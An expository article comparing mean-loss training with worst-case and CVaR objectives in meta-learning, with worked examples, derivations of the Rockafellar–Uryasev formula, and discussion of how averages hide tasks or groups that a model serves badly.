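# Minimising the average loss or the worst losses: when training for the mean leaves some tasks badly served

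## Tasks, losses and four ways to sum them up

A machine learning model that has to handle many different problems is usually trained by measuring how badly it does on each of a sample of problems and adjusting it to lower the mean. The mean can be low even when the model does very badly on a minority of the problems, so some researchers use training objectives that count only the single worst problem or the worst share of problems, such as the worst 30%. The mathematics comes partly from statistical learning theory, which studies when a low average on a sample carries over to new cases, and partly from finance, where investors need to measure rare large losses.

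Much of the work comparing these objectives is in meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples, which is called few-shot adaptation.

### Tasks and where they come from

A task is one of the many learning problems that a single model must handle. The usual toy example is curve fitting. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) made each task a sine wave with its own amplitude, between 0.1 and 5.0, and phase, between 0 and π. The model sees a few points on the wave, say five or ten, at random horizontal positions between −5 and 5, and must predict the curve's height across that whole range.

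The task distribution gives the probability of each task appearing in training. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020), which dates from 1998, places the learner in an "environment" of related tasks and assumes that an underlying probability distribution generates them. In its handwriting example, telling "A" from all other characters is one task and telling "B" from all others is another.

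The choice of task distribution determines how much each task counts in an average. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and treated each alphabet as a task. In its baseline, the probability of an alphabet was proportional to the number of different problems its characters can form. When each problem involves five characters, an alphabet of 40 characters gets about 42 times the weight of an alphabet of 20.

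Someone also has to decide what counts as one task. Finn and colleagues treated every wave as a separate task. Collins and colleagues divided the range of amplitudes into 490 slices of width 0.01 and treated each slice as one task containing waves of every phase. The loss on a slice is therefore already an average over many waves, and it can be low even if the loss is high for waves of certain phases. The grouping is probably harmless here, since Collins and colleagues found that phase had little effect on how hard a wave is to fit. When grouping human users or medical conditions into tasks, one would want to check whether differences within a group affect the loss.

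### The loss on a task, and adapting to it

The model parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The network that Finn and colleagues used for the sine waves is small, with two hidden layers of 40 units, but still has 1,761 parameters. The loss ℓ(τ, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on task τ; higher is worse. For curves, it is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and the true height.

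No fixed curve can fit all the waves well, because their heights differ at the same horizontal position. The model therefore has to adapt to each wave. When the phases cover a full circle, as in the version of Collins and colleagues, the best fixed curve under squared error is a flat line at zero. Its loss on waves of amplitude a, averaged over the phases, is a²/2, or 0.005 for the smallest waves and 12.5 for the largest. So losses are very unequal across tasks even when the model predicts the same flat line for all of them.

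Finn and colleagues proposed model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, for this adjustment. It trains a starting point θ from which a few steps of gradient descent fit a new task. For each task in a batch, the algorithm first samples K points, the support data, and takes a small step to lower the loss on them: θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ_support(θ), where η is the step size (0.01 in the sine-wave experiment, with ten points and a single step). It then samples fresh points from the same task, the query data, and computes the loss of the adapted parameters θ′ on them, because a model can match the support points and still get the rest of the curve wrong. The algorithm then moves θ itself to lower the sum of the query losses over the batch, and repeats the process with new tasks. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms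 "support" and "query"; *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) calls the same sets "context" and "target".

For a model of this kind, ℓ(τ, θ) is the loss after adaptation. A high value means that a few examples and a gradient step from θ were not enough to fit the task.

### The mean loss and what minimising it guarantees

Expected risk is the mean loss over the task distribution p:

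R(θ) = E[ℓ(τ, θ)], with τ drawn from p.

If there are finitely many tasks, this is the sum of their losses, each multiplied by the probability of its task. In practice nobody can compute it, because p is unknown or covers infinitely many tasks. What one can do is sample n tasks and average their losses:

R̂(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(τ₁, θ) + … + ℓ(τₙ, θ)].

This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected risk, computed from random draws. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the θ with the lowest R̂ as a stand-in for the θ with the lowest R. Vapnik stated this rule in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) for ordinary learning, where each draw is a single example from one problem. The same formulas apply in meta-learning, where each draw is a whole task.

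The case for ERM takes only a few lines. Suppose the sample is large enough that R̂ and R differ by at most ε, for every θ at once. Let θ̂ be the parameters that ERM picks and θ* the parameters with the lowest expected risk. Then

R(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ̂) + ε ≤ R̂(θ*) + ε ≤ R(θ*) + 2ε.

The outer two steps hold because R̂ is close to R, and the middle step holds because θ̂ has the lowest sampled mean. The expected risk of the chosen model is therefore within 2ε of the best attainable. This argument requires R̂ to be close to R for every θ at once. According to Vapnik, this uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for ERM to approach the lowest risk as the sample grows. The size of ε for a given number of tasks depends on sampling error.

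Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved a related bound for tasks. In his model, the learner selects a family of functions and then uses the member that best suits each new task. Given enough training tasks and enough examples of each, with high probability the expected loss on a new task exceeds the average loss on the training tasks by at most ε.

These results bound only how far the mean loss is from the best attainable mean, which may be poor if no setting of the parameters does well. They assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and they do not bound the loss on any individual task. Baxter noted right after his theorem that it "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks". He could limit only how many such tasks there are. When losses cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits the probability of drawing a task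 with a loss of γ or more to R/γ, where R is the mean loss. With a mean of 0.33, at most 16.5% of tasks can have a loss of 2.0 or higher, but the inequality does not identify those tasks or limit how large their losses can be.

Collins and colleagues go further and say that a method that minimises the average may do arbitrarily poorly on difficult or rare tasks. This is true for an unbounded loss such as squared error. For example, a task with probability one in a thousand and a loss of 100 adds only 0.1 to the mean. Baxter scaled his losses to lie between 0 and 1, which limits the loss on any single task, though a loss of 1 still means total failure on that task.

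Vapnik had noticed a similar difficulty within a single problem. He argued that using one function for all inputs is not necessarily a good strategy, because the available functions may include none that predicts well everywhere but several that each predict well in some region. His remedy was to fit a separate function around each input. Methods that focus on tasks with high loss instead keep one model, or one starting point, for all tasks and change the quantity that training minimises.

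### Ten tasks and four numbers

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on eight of ten equally likely tasks, 0.5 on the ninth and 2.0 on the tenth.

The mean is (8 × 0.1 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 10 = 0.33. None of the ten tasks has a loss near 0.33, and the tenth task alone contributes 0.2 of the 0.33.

The 0.8-quantile is the smallest value such that at least 80% of the tasks have a loss no higher. Eight of the ten tasks have a loss of 0.1, so the quantile is 0.1. People in finance call it the value-at-risk, or VaR, at confidence level 0.8, and it is the threshold where the worst 20% begins. The quantile jumps to 0.5 at levels just above 0.8, and to 2.0 at levels just above 0.9.

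The mean of the worst 20% is the mean of the two worst losses, (0.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.25. This is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* lists "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names for it, and shows how to compute the VaR and minimise the CVaR in one procedure. The CVaR is never lower than the VaR at the same level, so if the CVaR is low, the VaR is too. But the VaR can be low when the CVaR is high, as in this example, where the VaR is 0.1 and the CVaR is 1.25.

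The maximum is 2.0, the loss on the single worst task.

The four numbers respond to different changes in the list:

| Summary | The list as it stands | Worst loss doubles to 4.0 | Eight small losses double to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.8-quantile (VaR) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the worst 20% (CVaR) | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Any of the four can serve as a training objective, with θ chosen to minimise it. MAML minimises the mean. TR-MAML ("task-robust"), by Collins and colleagues, minimises the maximum over the training tasks. DR-MAML ("distributionally robust"), by Wang and colleagues, minimises the CVaR. Wang and colleagues considered the quantile but rejected it, partly because CVaR deals better with extreme tails. The second row of the table supports their choice, since the quantile stays at 0.1 even if the worst task's loss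 doubles or grows a hundredfold.

The mean and the maximum are also special cases of the CVaR. It equals the mean, 0.33, when the tail covers 100% of the tasks, and the maximum, 2.0, when the tail covers 10% or less and so includes only the tenth task.

CVaR is often defined as the average of all losses at or above the VaR, but this shorthand can fail when several tasks share the same loss. In the ten-task list, the VaR for the worst 20% is 0.1 and every loss is at or above it, so the shorthand returns the plain mean, 0.33. The definition in Wang and colleagues uses probability instead of a cut-off. It discards exactly the lowest 80% of the probability and rescales the rest to add up to one, which puts half the weight on 0.5 and half on 2.0. The worst 30% must also include one of the eight good tasks, which gives (0.1 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 3, or about 0.87. For the worst 25%, that third task counts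 half as much as the other two, which gives 1.02. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) describes the general case as a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. These details matter in training because a batch is always a short list. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, gave a similar reason for treating such cases, which is that models in use so often rest on scenarios and finite samples.

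### Which tail, and which α

The tail share s is the fraction of tasks, those with the highest losses, that an objective includes. The confidence level is α = 1 − s, so the worst 20% in the example has s = 0.2 and α = 0.8. Wang and colleagues use α in this sense. With a batch of five tasks and α = 0.4, their method updates the model on only the 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3 worst tasks. They trained on the worst 30% of tasks for sine waves (α = 0.7) and the worst half for images (α = 0.5).

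The meaning of α varies between papers. Some papers use α for the tail share itself, so α = 0.3 can mean the worst 30% in one paper and the worst 70% in another. In Finn and colleagues and in Collins and colleagues, α is instead the gradient step size.

Bad tasks have high losses and low rewards or accuracies, so they lie in the upper tail of a loss but the lower tail of a reward or an accuracy. The "worst" alphabet in the results of Collins and colleagues is therefore the one with the minimum accuracy, and the CVaR of an accuracy is the mean over the lowest share s. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, Finn and colleagues define the loss as the negative of the expected total reward, so bad tasks are again in the upper tail.

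## How an average over tasks conceals the ones done badly

A model can have a good average score and still do badly on some of its tasks. MMDFND, a program that detects fake news, has an average accuracy of 88.65% on Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) broke this figure down by subject and found an accuracy of 97.37% for military posts but 75.00% for science posts.

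Training for the mean can leave some tasks badly served in three main ways. The parameters with the lowest mean loss may be bad for a minority of tasks, because changes that would help those tasks would hurt the rest. The training sample may contain too few of the rare tasks, or none. People may also use the model on a different mix of tasks from the one in training. Sampling more tasks from the same distribution helps only in the second case.

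### When the lowest mean is bad for a minority

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and there are two tasks. The common task has probability 0.95 and loss θ², so it needs θ = 0. The rare task has probability 0.05 and loss (1 − θ)², so it needs θ = 1. The expected risk is

R(θ) = 0.95 θ² + 0.05 (1 − θ)².

The derivative of the mean loss, 1.9θ − 0.1(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.05. The loss there is 0.0025 on the common task and 0.9025 on the rare one, and the mean is 0.0475.

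Moving θ from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the rare task's loss by 0.0189 and raise the common task's loss by only 0.0011. But the common task counts 19 times as much, so the mean would go up.

Sampling more tasks barely helps the rare task. If a fraction f of the sampled tasks is the rare task, ERM picks θ = f. Averaged over all possible samples of n tasks, the rare task's loss is then 0.9025 + 0.0475/n, which is about 0.907 for ten tasks and 0.9025 for a thousand, and never falls below 0.9025. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows something similar for groups of users. Minimising the true expected risk, with no sampling error, can still fail to control a minority's loss.

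The same thing happens with more than two groups. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) considers several populations, each with its own best parameters, under squared loss. The mean loss is lowest at the average of those parameters, weighted by population size. A population with 5% of the weight therefore moves the answer only 5% of the way towards its own best parameters.

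A group's influence on the trained model also depends on how steeply its loss rises with error. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, a linear model predicts a number from five inputs, and the correct coefficient on the first input is higher by 1 whenever that input exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. Because the first input is large in those cases, an error in its coefficient adds a lot to the loss. Solving for the least-squares fit gives a coefficient about 0.22 above the correct one for the other 95%. That is more than the 0.05 that the group's size alone would suggest, but far short of the 1 that the group needs.

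### The choice of loss

How much a minority counts also depends on the loss function. If the two tasks have losses |θ| and |1 − θ| instead of their squares, the mean for θ between 0 and 1 is 0.05 + 0.9θ. It is lowest at θ = 0, where the rare task's loss is 1. The rare task has no influence on this answer as long as its share is below one half. With fourth powers, ERM gives θ ≈ 0.27 instead. The tasks and their probabilities are the same in all three versions, but higher powers penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones, so tasks with large errors have more influence on the result.

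Hashimoto and colleagues gave a similar example with one group of users at −1 and another at 1. Minimising squared loss puts the model at the mean of all the users, while minimising absolute loss puts it at the median, which is the larger group's position whenever the groups differ in size.

The minority loses all its influence only if the majority's loss has a sharp corner at its minimum, as |θ| does. Noise in the majority's data rounds off the corner. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives an example that fits a line through the origin under absolute loss. For 85% of the points the right slope is 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, and for the other 15% it is −1, with no noise. The paper reports that ERM picks a slope of 1, which gives the minority a loss of 1 and the majority about 0.80. However, the mean loss computed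 from the paper's description is lowest at a slope of about 0.66, where the minority's loss is 0.83 and the majority's is 0.81. So I would not use this example as proof that absolute loss neglects minorities, although the noise-free version above does show it.

### What adaptation changes

A model that adapts to each task can resolve some conflicts. Suppose the model takes one gradient step of size 0.25 on the squared loss of whichever of the two tasks it is given. The step halves the distance to the task's optimum and so cuts the loss to a quarter. The best starting point is still θ = 0.05, but the rare task's loss after adaptation is about 0.23 instead of 0.90. A step of size 0.5 would reduce both losses to zero and remove the conflict.

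Real tasks adapt at different speeds. If adaptation removes 99% of the common task's loss but only 36% of the rare task's, the mean after adaptation is 0.95 × 0.01 × θ² + 0.05 × 0.64 × (1 − θ)², which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.77. Training for the mean now puts the starting point near the rare task, because adaptation removes nearly all of the common task's loss from any starting point. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) proves a consistent result for linear regression with easy tasks and hard ones, on which gradient descent converges slowly. MAML gains substantially over training without adaptation only if the tasks differ in hardness and the hard tasks' optima lie close together, far from the centre of the easy tasks' optima.

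If the hard tasks are scattered, one starting point cannot be near all of them. *Structured Prediction for Conditional Meta-Learning* (2020) argues that dissimilar tasks can need substantially different starting parameters, so that no good common starting point exists, and proposes choosing the starting point for each task from that task's own data. *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine-Tuning* (2020) analyses the gain from doing this when tasks fall into clusters, each with its own centre. Both approaches remove the conflict between tasks by giving up the shared starting point, but they still minimise the average loss.

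### When the sample misses rare tasks

Adding a second parameter to the model isolates the effect of missing tasks. The common task still has loss θ₁², but the rare task now has loss (1 − θ₂)², so the two tasks no longer compete. If the rare task appears in the sample even once, ERM sets θ₂ = 1 and both losses are zero. If it never appears, training doesn't affect θ₂. A model that started with θ₂ = 0 then has a loss of 1 on the rare task, even though its average loss on the sampled tasks is zero. A larger sample does fix this problem, because it makes missing the rare task less likely.

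In practice a group can suffer from both conflict and a lack of data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separated the causes by splitting a group's expected error into three parts:

- Variance is the error that comes from having one particular training set rather than another.
- Bias is the error that remains because the average prediction over training sets differs from the best possible one, for instance when the model is too inflexible to fit the group.
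- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the inputs do not determine the outcome.

They modelled a group's error as a function of its number of training examples n by the curve an^(−b) + d, where a, b and d are constants for that group. The first term shrinks as n grows, leaving d, which contains the noise and whatever bias remains with unlimited data. Two groups with the same error today can therefore improve by very different amounts as data is added. If a group's error is mostly variance, collecting more examples will help. If it is mostly noise, one has to measure something new about each case, and if it is mostly bias, one has to change the model.

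Adding examples from the group that does badly helps in some cases but not in others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text classifiers on a random part of each dataset, then fine-tuned them on eleven sets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. *Representation Matters* (2021) had measured group accuracy in much the same way. A skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none of them. A chest X-ray classifier did equally well on older patients whether or not they were in the fine-tuning data. Across the real datasets, the slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14.

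In the experiments by Alloula and colleagues, neither a subgroup's rarity nor the model's initial performance on it predicted whether it would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the initial X-ray data, yet increasing their share in fine-tuning did not reduce their loss. The benefit correlated instead with how far apart the two subgroups in the mix lay in the pre-trained model's internal representation. If they lie close together, training on one largely serves the other too. These experiments varied the mix at a fixed total, so they do not show what a larger dataset would do, but they are a good reason to run a small trial before paying for a lot of new data.

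### When deployment weighs tasks differently

An average also depends on the weights given to the tasks. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a humanoid robot may learn quickly to walk on plain roads but struggle on rough ones. Suppose the rough road is the rare task, with 5% of the weight in training, and the model has settled on θ = 0.05. If half of the roads in deployment are rough, the mean loss becomes (0.0025 + 0.9025)/2 = 0.4525, more than nine times the 0.0475 measured in training, even though the loss on each kind of road is unchanged. Sampling more roads in the training proportions would not reveal this increase, because it would only estimate the training average more precisely.

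Someone who knows the new proportions can weight the mean by them and retrain, which gives θ = 0.5 here. Whether this is necessary again depends on whether the tasks conflict. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied problems in which the mix of inputs changes between training and use but the relation between inputs and outputs does not. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as its loss. They proved that if some setting of the parameters describes the true relation, plain maximum likelihood on the training data is, up to a constant factor, as good in the worst case as any method. If no setting does, reweighting the examples to match deployment can be better. The training proportions affect how many examples one needs even when such a setting exists.

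A test set can also weight tasks wrongly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents a model's knowledge as points scattered at random along a line, with errors growing in the gaps between them. If the average gap has length 1/λ, a user's task at a random place on the line falls in a gap of average length 2/λ, because long gaps cover more of the line. A benchmark whose tasks come mostly from regions with dense training data will therefore make the model look better than its users find it.

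The model can even change how much each group counts in the average. In another example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the two groups of users at −1 and 1 start out equal in size and the model is at 0, so both have a squared loss of 1. Users with higher losses are more likely to leave. Under one plausible rule for how many stay, any small imbalance grows, because the model moves towards the larger group, more of the smaller group leave, and the model moves further. In the limit, the model's position matches one group, whose loss falls to 0, while the other group's loss rises to 4. Hardly anyone from the second group is left, so the average over current users falls from 1 towards 0, and anyone watching only that average would think the service had improved.

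### When the mean is enough

An average conceals bad results when the tasks with high loss make up a small share of the total. Training for the average leaves their losses high when the parameters they need would give the other tasks high losses. In the two-task example with squared losses, a rare task of probability p ends up with a loss of (1 − p)², and the mean is p(1 − p), so as the task becomes rarer, its loss rises and the mean falls. At p = 0.3 the rare task's loss is 0.49 and the mean is 0.21. At p = 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.0099.

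The same solution can minimise both the mean loss and the worst losses. Duchi and Namkoong showed this for linear regression when the model has the right form and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The true coefficients then minimise the probability that the loss exceeds any given threshold, so they minimise both the mean and the CVaR.

Model merging combines the weights of models trained on separate tasks into one model. *HR-Merge* (2026) sets the strength of its merging method by maximising mean accuracy, relative to the accuracy of each task's specialist model. In all twelve settings tested, accuracy improved on both the worst task and the average of the worst quarter, though a higher mean could have come at the expense of the weaker tasks. In one setting with 20 tasks, accuracy on the worst task rose from 68.45% to 80.94%. The method weights its corrections by the room for improvement,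 so I would not expect every method tuned on the mean to do as well.

The mean is also enough if it is very small. Let T be the mean loss on the worst share s of tasks (the CVaR) and U the mean loss on the rest. Then

mean = s × T + (1 − s) × U.

If losses cannot be negative, U is at least zero, so T is at most mean/s. A mean of 0.02 thus allows an average loss of up to 0.4 on the worst 5% of tasks and up to 2.0 on the worst 1%. This limit is reassuring only if a loss of 2.0 does little harm. The actual loss can be close to the limit. In the two-task example, the limit for the worst 5% is 0.0475/0.05 = 0.95, and the actual average loss is 0.9025.

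The same reasoning applies when tasks conflict only slightly. A task's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss attainable on that task. Suppose some setting of the parameters has an excess loss of at most 0.001 on every task. The setting with the lowest mean loss must then also have a mean excess loss of at most 0.001. Its average excess loss over any 5% of the tasks is therefore at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. Those tasks may still have high losses, but no other setting of the same model could lower their average loss by more than 0.02.

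### What one average score tells a reader

ERM succeeds by its own standard at θ = 0.05, because every other θ gives a higher mean loss. The mean may also be close to the lowest attainable when the sample misses a very rare task. If the proportions of the tasks change in deployment, ERM's guarantee no longer applies. Someone who objects to a loss of 0.9025 on the rare task is objecting to minimising the mean, and has to argue that such unequal results are unacceptable.

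An average does predict the average over many new tasks from the same source, provided that it covers enough tasks and, as *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) shows, enough examples of each. Together with the mean/s limit, it also rules out the very worst possibilities. The limit is weak for fake-news detection. MMDFND's average error is 11.35%, so if every post counts equally, the program could be wrong on every post in a subject that makes up 11% of the posts.

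The average does not show how the losses are spread. A mean of 0.0475 could come from a loss of 0.0475 on every task or from the very unequal pair in the example. The average also does not settle which of two models is better on a particular user's tasks. On Weibo21, the detectors DAMMFND and EGMD average 91.58% and 91.63%, but they score 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst subjects. (*Where Detectors Fail* proposes EGMD, so an independent comparison would be welcome.) *Position* (2026), which criticises claims that a model is the best in its field, gives the example of choosing a chemistry tutor by the average score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, when the model with the highest average may be weak in chemistry. The paper accepts that choosing by the mean is reasonable for many applications and objects only to treating a higher mean as proof of general superiority.

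Reporting a score for each group of tasks helps only if the groups separate the tasks done badly from those done well. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), high overall accuracy in medical imaging can mask a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer. A separate score for "cancer" would also hide this failure if common subtypes made up most of the cases.

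Separate scores also help to find the cause. If a rare task has a high loss even on its own training data, the cause is probably conflict or noise. If its loss is low in training but high on fresh examples, it probably needs more data. Chen and colleagues recommend refitting the model on resampled training sets to estimate how much of a group's error is variance. Bias and noise are much harder to tell apart, but the noise is the same for every model, so comparing two models on the same group can still show which has less bias.

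## Objectives that give the worst tasks more weight

In the two-task example, ERM leaves the rare task with a loss of 0.9025. Any other θ has a higher mean loss, so getting a different model requires minimising something other than the mean. A common choice is the CVaR, the mean loss over the worst share s of tasks. Its exact definition starts from the VaR, the loss at which that worst share begins.

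### Defining the VaR and the CVaR

Fix the parameters θ and let F(ξ) be the probability that a randomly drawn task has a loss of at most ξ. On the ten-task list, F is 0.8 at a loss of 0.1, 0.9 at 0.5 and 1 at 2.0. The VaR at confidence level α is the lowest threshold that covers at least a fraction α of the tasks:

VaR_α(θ) = min {ξ : F(ξ) ≥ α}.

The CVaR is the mean of the "tail distribution", which Rockafellar and Uryasev define by its own cumulative probabilities:

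F_α(ξ) = 0 for ξ below the VaR, and (F(ξ) − α)/(1 − α) for ξ at or above it.

Subtracting α removes the best fraction α of the probability. Dividing by 1 − α, which is the tail share s, makes the remaining probability add up to one. For the worst 25% of the list, F_α is 0.2 at a loss of 0.1, 0.6 at 0.5 and 1 at 2.0. The three losses therefore have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which give the mean of 1.02 found earlier.

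This tail includes only 0.05 of the 0.8 probability on a loss of 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe this as splitting an atom of probability. The terminology can mislead, because some authors use "tail VaR" for the average of losses at or above the VaR and "mean shortfall" for the average of those strictly above it, while others use both terms for the CVaR itself.

### Why the VaR makes a poor objective

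Minimising the VaR can be worse for a minority than minimising the mean. In the two-task example with α = 0.8, the VaR is always the common task's loss, θ², because that task has 95% of the probability. Minimising it gives θ = 0, where the rare task's loss is 1, higher than under ERM. Once α exceeds 0.95, the VaR becomes the larger of the two losses, so a tiny increase in α can move the best θ from 0, which fits the common task perfectly, to 0.5, where the two losses are equal.

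The problem with the VaR, as in the ten-task list, is that it does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. According to Rockafellar and Uryasev, it is also hard to minimise because it can jump as the decision changes.

They also object that the VaR is not a "coherent" risk measure. Coherence is a set of conditions from the finance literature. A loss that is certain to be c must have risk c. If one model's loss is no higher than another's on every task, its risk must be no higher either. Doubling all losses must double the risk, and the risk of a sum must not exceed the sum of the risks. The CVaR satisfies all of these, but the VaR can violate the last one. Suppose a robot's loss on a task is its position error plus its speed error. One task in ten has a position error of 10, a different one has a speed error of 10, and all other errors are zero. At α = 0.85 the VaR of each kind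 of error is 0, but the VaR of the total is 10, because two tasks in ten have a loss of 10. Checking the VaR of each error separately would therefore not reveal the problem. The CVaR is about 6.7 for each kind of error and 10 for the total, so it satisfies the condition.

If the losses follow a normal distribution, VaR and CVaR rank models with the same mean loss in the same order. At α = 0.95, the VaR is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations and the CVaR is the mean plus 2.06. The VaR is also a reasonable measure when a task simply passes or fails and all failures are equally bad. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, asks whether exceeding such a threshold means inconvenience or disaster. If the answer varies from task to task, a quantile leaves out important information about how bad the failures are.

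### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing the CVaR from its definition takes two steps: find the VaR, then average the tail. During training this is awkward, because the tail changes whenever θ changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that a single minimisation does both:

CVaR_α(θ) = min over ξ of G(ξ), where G(ξ) = ξ + E[(ℓ(τ, θ) − ξ)₊]/(1 − α).

The notation (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expectation includes only the part of each loss above ξ.

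To find the minimum, raise ξ by a tiny amount. The first term grows by that amount. The excess (ℓ − ξ)₊ shrinks by the same amount on every task with a loss above ξ and stays at zero on the others, so its mean falls at the rate P(ℓ > ξ) = 1 − F(ξ). The derivative is therefore

G′(ξ) = 1 − (1 − F(ξ))/(1 − α) = (F(ξ) − α)/(1 − α).

The slope is negative while F(ξ) is below α and positive once F(ξ) is above α, so the minimum is at the value of ξ where F(ξ) reaches α, which is the VaR. If F jumps past α without equalling it, the slope changes sign at the jump, and the minimum is there.

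G equals the CVaR at this point. The CVaR is the mean of the tail distribution, which is the VaR plus the average amount by which tail losses exceed it. Only losses above the VaR contribute to that excess, and the tail distribution multiplies their probabilities by 1/(1 − α). So the CVaR is VaR + E[(ℓ − VaR)₊]/(1 − α), which is G(VaR).

For the worst 20% of the ten tasks, 1/(1 − α) is 5. At ξ = 0.1 the excesses are 0.4 and 1.9, their mean over all ten tasks is 0.23, and

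G(0.1) = 0.1 + 5 × 0.23 = 1.25,

as before. Other thresholds give values at least as high, such as 1.65 at ξ = 0 and 1.5 at ξ = 1. Between 0.1 and 0.5 the function is flat at 1.25, because F is exactly 0.8 there, and the VaR is the lower end of this interval.

The formula lets us minimise the CVaR by minimising G over θ and ξ together, without computing the tail separately for each θ. Any value of ξ gives an upper bound on the CVaR. If every task's loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of θ, then G is jointly convex in θ and ξ, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Neural network losses are generally not convex in θ, and the algorithms that train these networks on the tail have to use approximations.

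### From the mean to the worst case

Setting α = 0 in the definition gives F_α = F, so the CVaR is the mean.

If the highest loss has probability greater than 1 − α, it makes up the whole tail, and the CVaR equals the maximum. If there are infinitely many tasks, each with zero probability, the CVaR reaches the maximum only in the limit as α approaches 1.

Between these ends the CVaR rises smoothly with α, even on a short list. As α goes from 0.79 to 0.80 to 0.81, the CVaR rises from about 1.20 to 1.25 to 1.29, while the VaR jumps from 0.1 to 0.5. The CVaR's stability is useful in practice because the choice between a 20% tail and a 19% tail is arbitrary.

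### The two tasks again

For θ below 0.5, the rare task has the higher loss. With a tail share s of at least 0.05, the tail then consists of the whole rare task, with probability 0.05, and enough of the common task to make up the rest:

CVaR = [0.05 (1 − θ)² + (s − 0.05) θ²]/s.

The derivative is zero at θ = 0.05/s. This is the solution as long as it does not exceed 0.5, which requires s to be at least 0.1. With a smaller s, the rare task fills more than half of the tail, so raising θ keeps lowering the CVaR until θ reaches 0.5. Beyond that point the common task has the higher loss and takes over the tail, and the CVaR rises again. The solution for every s is therefore

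θ = min(0.05/s, 0.5).

| Tail share s | θ | Common task's loss | Rare task's loss | Mean loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.0875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mean loss in this example is 0.0475 + (θ − 0.05)², so the first steps away from ERM raise it very little. Going from s = 1 to s = 0.5 moves θ to 0.1, which lowers the rare task's loss by 0.0925 and raises the mean by only 0.0025. A mild tail objective can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who cares mostly about the average. The last step to equal losses, from s = 0.2 to s = 0.1, lowers the rare task's loss by 0.3125 but raises the mean by 0.1625, and it leaves the common task's loss a hundred times as high as under ERM.

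Duchi and Namkoong proved a related result for several populations with equal noise, where the loss is the squared distance between a data point and the model's guess. As s shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution moves from the weighted average of the populations' centres to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any centre. In that limit, the populations' sizes no longer affect the solution. Their method takes the tail over individual data points and does not use population labels.

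### CVaR as the worst reweighting

There is another way to read the CVaR, in which the tail does not come up. Suppose that the probabilities of the tasks in use may differ from those in training, but that no task's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/s. The CVaR is the highest mean loss that any such change can produce:

CVaR = max over q of E_q[ℓ], where q(τ) ≤ p(τ)/s for every task τ.

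This makes CVaR training a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means minimising the highest mean loss over a set of reweighted distributions.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short proof. For any allowed q and any ξ,

E_q[ℓ] ≤ ξ + E_q[(ℓ − ξ)₊] ≤ ξ + E_p[(ℓ − ξ)₊]/s.

The first inequality comes from dropping the negative values of ℓ − ξ, and the second from the limit on q. Minimising the right-hand side over ξ gives the CVaR, so no allowed q can give a higher mean. The tail distribution is an allowed q with exactly this mean, so the bound is attainable.

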